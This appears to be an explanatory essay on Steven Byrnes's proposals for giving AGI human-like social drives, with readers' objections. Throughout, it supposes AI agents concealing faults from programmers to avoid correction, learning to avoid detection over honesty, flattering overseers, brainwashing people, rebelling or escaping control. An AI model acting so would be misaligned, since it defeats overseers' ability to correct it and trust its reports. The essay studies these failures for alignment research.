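Programmers normally fix such faults by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while, until an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction and hide the fault. One reader suggested that companies may have to solve the problem anyway to build extremely capable systems, so the tools for safety would arrive with the capabilities. Byrnes thought the companies would soon train out flagrant lying, because they can see it. But this training wouldn't remove faults that an agent conceals.

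He contrasts the scheming agent with himself in a thought experiment. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a series of secret bargains. On the first day, he can save 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him. By the tenth day, he can destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would accept the first bargain but refuse the last, even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant to him.

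A reader guessed that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep accepting, and attributed much of human restraint to the police and to people's dependence on one another. Byrnes agreed, and he uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible, not that they are common.

His 2025 explanation gave some of the credit to the pause in learning that keeps sympathy from fading when nobody else is present, but in 2026 he wrote that he had overstated this. He now thinks that such a pause by itself leads to things like phobias, and that the important factor is a reward that responds to the belief that the aliens are happy.

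### Correcting desires too much or too little

Any reward function that people write will probably contain mistakes, and an agent that keeps learning from it will tend to find them. Its desires come to fit the reward function so closely that they also fit the errors, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. One remedy is to stop updating the desires at some point while the agent keeps learning facts, but this leads to under-sculpting, where the agent is left with desires that were not fully corrected.

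Stopping early helps only if the agent learns the right desire first, and Byrnes doubts that it would. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the agent to understand what others believe. But people become visibly annoyed when they catch a lie, so he expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to be honest. The order of its experiences, or chance, could also affect which desires it ends up with.

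Even a good desire may not stay good after the programmers freeze it. If they make the agent want human flourishing, its concept of flourishing will keep changing as it learns, and it will eventually meet a case where the usual signs of flourishing conflict. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that wants to be helpful and has to decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. A person would think it over and notice how each answer felt, but the agent might choose almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

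Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because they consult their own inborn reactions to judge whether something counts as flourishing. This makes the concept seem easy to extend to new cases, but an agent without those reactions would have to extend it some other way. A reader replied that the language model Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, so an AGI might also acquire decent moral intuitions. Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about this wrongly, but he still attributes the good behaviour of current models mainly to imitation, which his imagined agent would lack.

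Another reader noted that the words "over" and "under" suggest a safe middle, even though an agent can have both problems at once. For example, it might hold on to a mistaken idea of honesty while exploiting an error in how its programmers measure happiness.

### Pleasure and pride

Byrnes would leave out two of the four social rewards, the hostile ones. If the programmers keep the friend-enemy parameter above zero, the agent will never enjoy anyone's suffering or pick fights for pleasure. He thinks it could still resist bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But the agent may have to use its own feelings to recognise other people's, as he thinks humans do, and then it might fail to recognise spite if it had never felt any. He suggests it may need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

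A reader doubted that anyone can separate the friendly and hostile drives, and expected a system to resist the attempt as it grew more capable. Nothing in Byrnes's theory prevents programmers from holding the parameter fixed. But an agent without spite could still learn to treat people as obstacles.

An agent with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, regardless of what they wanted. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. It might also kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

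Approval Reward works against this, because an agent that had it would dislike the thought of people objecting to the heroin. It might also come to take pride in being honest, following norms and respecting what others want. Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and the effects of the two together harder still.

He thinks honesty has to come from pride because he can't find a simple goal that would produce it. If an agent wants people to be pleased with its answer today, it will tell them what they want to hear. If it wants them to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to seize power and brainwash them.

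Byrnes also believes that human institutions depend on this pride. He estimates that roughly 99 per cent of people see following and enforcing norms as worthwhile in itself, so they have a fair chance of finding and removing a corrupt judge or police officer. If agents had no such motive, the rules would have to work even when everyone, including the enforcers, was looking for ways around them, and he thinks no society has ever had rules like that.

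### Whom the agent counts as a person

An agent with both friendly rewards could still apply them to the wrong things. It might care no more about people than most people care about bacteria. Or it might care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources on them instead of on helping people.

Programmers could use ordinary machine learning to give the agent detectors for human faces and voices. Byrnes is inclined to tune these to people and not to animals. He reasons that people mostly want animals to be well when this requires no sacrifice, so an agent that cared about people would look after animals too. This indirect concern would give animals little protection where treating them well is expensive, as it often is on farms.

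The detectors are only a starting point, and later learning can change what a person cares about. Someone who thinks of bees as automatons may begin to care about them after reading an essay about them or finding that her friends care. Byrnes speculates that realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until a cultural change between about 1300 and 800 BC. An agent that kept learning could similarly come to see people differently.

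One reader was more worried about an agent that cares about everyone, but very unequally. It might devote itself to one country's security. Suppose its concern falls with the square of a person's distance from it, whether geographic or ideological. Someone ten times as far away then counts a hundredth as much, or a ten-thousandth as much if concern falls with the fourth power. Such an agent would pass any test that measured only whether it cared about strangers at all.

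A drive for approval also depends on the agent valuing the person who approves. People give less weight to the opinions of distant groups than to those of friends, and they do not choose a lunch or a partner to please birds, although birds have preferences. Another reader argued that an AGI might regard people the way people regard birds, and perhaps care only what other AGIs thought. Byrnes answered that this depends on the details of the design, because programmers might have controls with no equivalent in a brain.

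They would probably need such controls, because an agent with an exact copy of the human drive would care less about people's approval as it became more powerful, just as Byrnes's theory implies rulers do.

### When nobody can catch the agent

Byrnes presents the next two dangers as an internal debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with the human desire to be admired could brainwash everyone into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

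The pessimist adds that human honesty seems to depend on the risk of exposure. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could detect, so it would not picture itself getting caught.

The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride, which doesn't require a real audience. Some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them. They care about how they are acting, not about bringing about a future in which the character admires them, so they don't plan to brainwash the character into liking them.

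The pessimist accepts this in the short term but thinks pride needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval, because people often start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. This is weak evidence, since he is only one ruler and his power was not absolute. The optimist also suggests that any such need may depend on an adjustable feature of the brain, which programmers could set differently in an artificial agent.

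The optimist's best argument comes from Byrnes's own honesty. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he happily disagrees with people in public when he knows it will annoy them, as long as he is confident that he is right. If he were driven by fear of other people's displeasure, he would worry less about such lies and avoid those disagreements. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest and correct.

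A reader suggested that the pessimist could explain this too, because someone confident of being right may expect others to agree eventually. The example also comes from the introspection of one man, who has never had the power of a superintelligence. Byrnes concludes that virtue can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the agent's pride develops in the right way.

Pride can also go wrong when someone changes whose approval they imagine. One person wrote to Byrnes that he had done this deliberately, replacing a vague onlooker with a fictional type of person of his own choosing. He said he soon felt proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of people he loved hardly affected him. This is a single anonymous report, but an agent that could edit its own code might make such a change much more thoroughly. Another reader worried that an agent would find clever ways to fool the people whose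 approval it wanted. Byrnes replied that he also has "strong concerns" about whether Approval Reward would work in an AGI, though he knows of no proof that it can't.

A different safeguard would be to make the agent risk-averse. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose AIs that would accept a small, certain payment instead of gambling on a takeover. When a reader recommended this idea, Byrnes gave a counterexample in which a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and the agent's honest advice will prevent a disaster only if people accept it. If failure is equally bad for the agent either way, rebelling is the better choice unless people are more than 50 per cent likely to accept the advice. The reader expected people to defer to the agent by then. Byrnes answered that an agent that no longer needs permission doesn't have to rebel, because it can already do what it likes.

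### Whether the pursuit of outcomes wears virtue down

The pessimist also worries about an agent with both good scruples and a desire for some outcome. If it wants a universe full of pleasure and also wants to follow social norms, it may gradually shift the norms until they permit what it wants. This could happen without anyone intending it, just as human cultures have drifted a long way with hardly any planning.

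The optimist answers that an honest and respectful agent would notice where its actions were leading and object. The optimist adds that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very powerful agent could look ahead. The pessimist calls this cheating, because pride was supposed to be safe on the grounds that it concerned the agent's present conduct, and now it has to concern the distant future as well. The optimist replies that someone can take pride in the whole story of her life, including how she treats people now and what she leaves behind.

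One of Byrnes's readers gave an example of how a scruple can fail. A man's quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. If he thinks of wearing a mask that filters the air, his dislike of the smell no longer gives him a reason to avoid the passage. The reader fears that a highly intelligent agent would treat its scruples the same way, finding plans that don't trigger them or training itself to stop minding. Ordinary human values may survive in people only because people don't search hard enough for ways around them.

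This objection is serious if the agent only dislikes the feeling of lying, and weaker if it cares whether it will still be honest next year. Byrnes needs his agent to have the more far-sighted kind of pride, but he hasn't shown how to produce it reliably.

The optimist also argues that some balance between the two rewards must work. If Sympathy Reward is extremely weak, it does nothing, and if it is extremely strong, it overwhelms everything else. Somewhere in between, it should matter without taking over. For example, suppose the agent scores each plan as follows:

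score = w × (people's pleasure) + (approval)

The weight w sets the strength of sympathy. Leaving people alone gives them a pleasure of 0.4 and earns the agent an approval of 0.5. Drugging them gives them a pleasure of 1 and earns the agent an approval of −0.8. The agent leaves people alone if w is below about 2.2. But if it later invents a drug that gives a pleasure of 10, it will leave people alone only if w is below about 0.14.

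A balance that was safe when the programmers tested it could therefore fail after one discovery. They could limit how much any one person's pleasure counts, but the agent might then create more beings to please. Byrnes accepts that nobody knows the right setting. He concludes that the problem could still ruin the plan in practice, though the pessimist was wrong to call it unsolvable in principle.

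The optimist's last argument is that humans have both motives and don't force one another into experience machines. The pessimist agrees about the short term but answers that humanity may be heading that way in the long run.

### Two routes to pride

Whether the agent stays honest depends on how it comes to take pride in honesty. Byrnes describes two ways pride like this can develop, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

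In the person-first route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He talks about wine, sees that they are pleased, and learns to enjoy being that sort of person. In the desire-first route, Bob loves drinking wine. When he meets someone who is also excited about it, he finds that person exciting and begins to admire them. He then feels proud of his own knowledge because they would admire it.

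Byrnes thinks the desire-first route may also work more directly. He used to say that people who love something mistakenly assume that everyone else will love it too. A very intelligent agent would soon correct that belief and might lose its pride too. He now suspects that the excitement spreads from one thought to another without any false belief, in which case the pride would be more likely to last. He is quite uncertain about this and thinks it is important to settle.

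The person-first route has a serious drawback for an AGI. Suppose the programmers make the agent want the approval of a man called Hugh. He praises 100 of its answers, of which 80 are honest and 20 only sound honest. A desire to be honest would account for 80 of the rewards, but a desire to sound honest would account for all 100. Byrnes also expects the agent to learn to sound honest first, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how its answer comes across. The agent would then have an ordinary desire for status and be willing to lie to get it.

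He therefore prefers to start with a desire, making the agent dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. This desire alone wouldn't make the agent safe, since any agent with a goal has reason to avoid confusion. But he thinks that, combined with social drives, it could lead the agent to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, as he believes happened to him.

He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website but not alter them. It would try to work out how people could protect themselves from dangerous AI, then tell them what it had found, even if they didn't like it. This is currently his favourite plan, although he writes that "I hate it and expect it to fail". The agent might be wrong, or people might ignore it. It might also escape and act on its own conclusions if it cared too much about the future, or fail to work on the questions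 that matter if it cared too little.

One reader asked how such an agent would choose which truths to pursue, and suspected that status unconsciously guides human truth-seekers. Byrnes answered that the agent should have some long-term goals, a love of understanding, and principles it is proud of. But if the reader is right about people, the human example may work partly because of the desire for status that Byrnes wants to leave out.

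He admits that the plan appeals to him partly because it would copy his own temperament. He also says that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about humans would ever invent something so convoluted. He finds that terrifying when he is pessimistic, but when he is optimistic he hopes the human method is just one example of a simpler and more general one.

### Building the drives into a machine

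To copy the human mechanism, programmers would need to supply three things:

| What the agent needs | How programmers might supply it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human feelings that the reward function can find | Give the agent similar feelings, label the concepts it learns, or build the concepts by hand | Nobody has a complete model of human emotions |
| A tendency to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people | Detect faces and voices, direct its attention to the person, and reward it for paying attention | The detectors may include or exclude the wrong beings |
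| A reward that responds to the resulting thoughts | Show it videos of people, and let people talk to it and react to what it does | Live approval also rewards flattery |

Byrnes leans towards labelling concepts that the agent has learned for itself. The agent would watch many videos of people and form its own concepts of anger, joy and so on, and the programmers would then look inside it to find and label them. This would solve the symbol grounding problem in a way that evolution could not, because programmers can inspect what the agent has learned. He thinks it makes little sense to build the concepts by hand, because an agent given a list of emotions would still have to learn how each one relates to faces, voices and situations.

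It is unclear whether labelling would be enough for the desire-first route. That route may require the agent itself to feel excitement, and Byrnes hasn't worked out whether the agent would need other human-like emotions.

Videos could produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in them aren't reacting to the agent. For approval, Byrnes suggests ordinary conversation, in which a person asks for help with a problem and says "great!" when the agent solves it. The programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts, which he notes is control that parents don't have over whom their teenagers admire.

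This raises the same problem as with Hugh, since the agent could learn to flatter whoever the programmers choose. Byrnes would still include real people, because the agent is supposed to share its discoveries with them and wanting their approval could encourage it to respect their wishes. He hopes to balance these benefits against the risk of flattery but doesn't say how.

### How far its values should change

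Approval Reward would also affect what the agent thinks of its own desires. An agent without Approval Reward has a straightforward reason to keep its desires. If it wants to cure cancer, for example, continuing to want this makes it more likely to succeed. People, by contrast, are often happy for their values to change, and see this as growing wiser.

Byrnes attributes the difference to how imagined approval affects self-image. People whose friends admire open-mindedness want to be open to change. An agent like this might be more willing to accept correction, but its future values would be harder to predict. Byrnes expects it could change a great deal by reflecting on its desires, perhaps more than people do, because it would have more ways to modify itself.

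His 2026 notes describe two dilemmas about such changes. One concerns the agent's immediate reactions to things as good or bad, honest or dishonest. If the programmers keep training these reactions with new labels, the agent will eventually invent technologies or reach situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the agent's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old training no longer means what it did.

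The other dilemma concerns values such as the belief that torture is bad. If the programmers don't fix this belief in place, they can't be sure what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge. If they do fix it, they prevent moral progress and make the agent's values brittle.

Byrnes says he spent some time rejecting each plan because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other. He now regards both dilemmas as facts of life, which humanity would face even if AGI were impossible. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep training the agent's reactions and leave its values free to change, as happens with people now. He would rely on the agent's foresight to protect the values it cared about most. His answer therefore depends on the dispute about whether caring about outcomes weakens virtue, because an agent whose scruples don't extend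 to the future would have no reason to protect them.

His preferred plan would delay some of the danger, since the agent would start giving advice before anyone had used the strangest new technologies. But he thinks hard philosophical reflection could unsettle its concepts even without new technology.

One of Byrnes's readers thinks he puts too much weight on instinct. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer and rarely objected. The reader credits much of the later improvement to culture and careful reasoning, and would rather have the world run by Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly chosen human's. Byrnes replied that moral movements still draw on inborn feelings such as compassion, which is why nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. Both could be right, since reasoning may have extended a compassion that was already there. In that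 case, copying the human drives into an agent would give it a reason to care about people, but wouldn't guarantee that it would be any kinder than most people have been.

Another reader suggested that the agent should predict where each change to itself would lead before accepting it. The agent could then reject a change for leading to torture, and not merely for removing a concept the agent happened to have. The reader added that the agent would still need decent values to begin with and some willingness to defer to human feedback.
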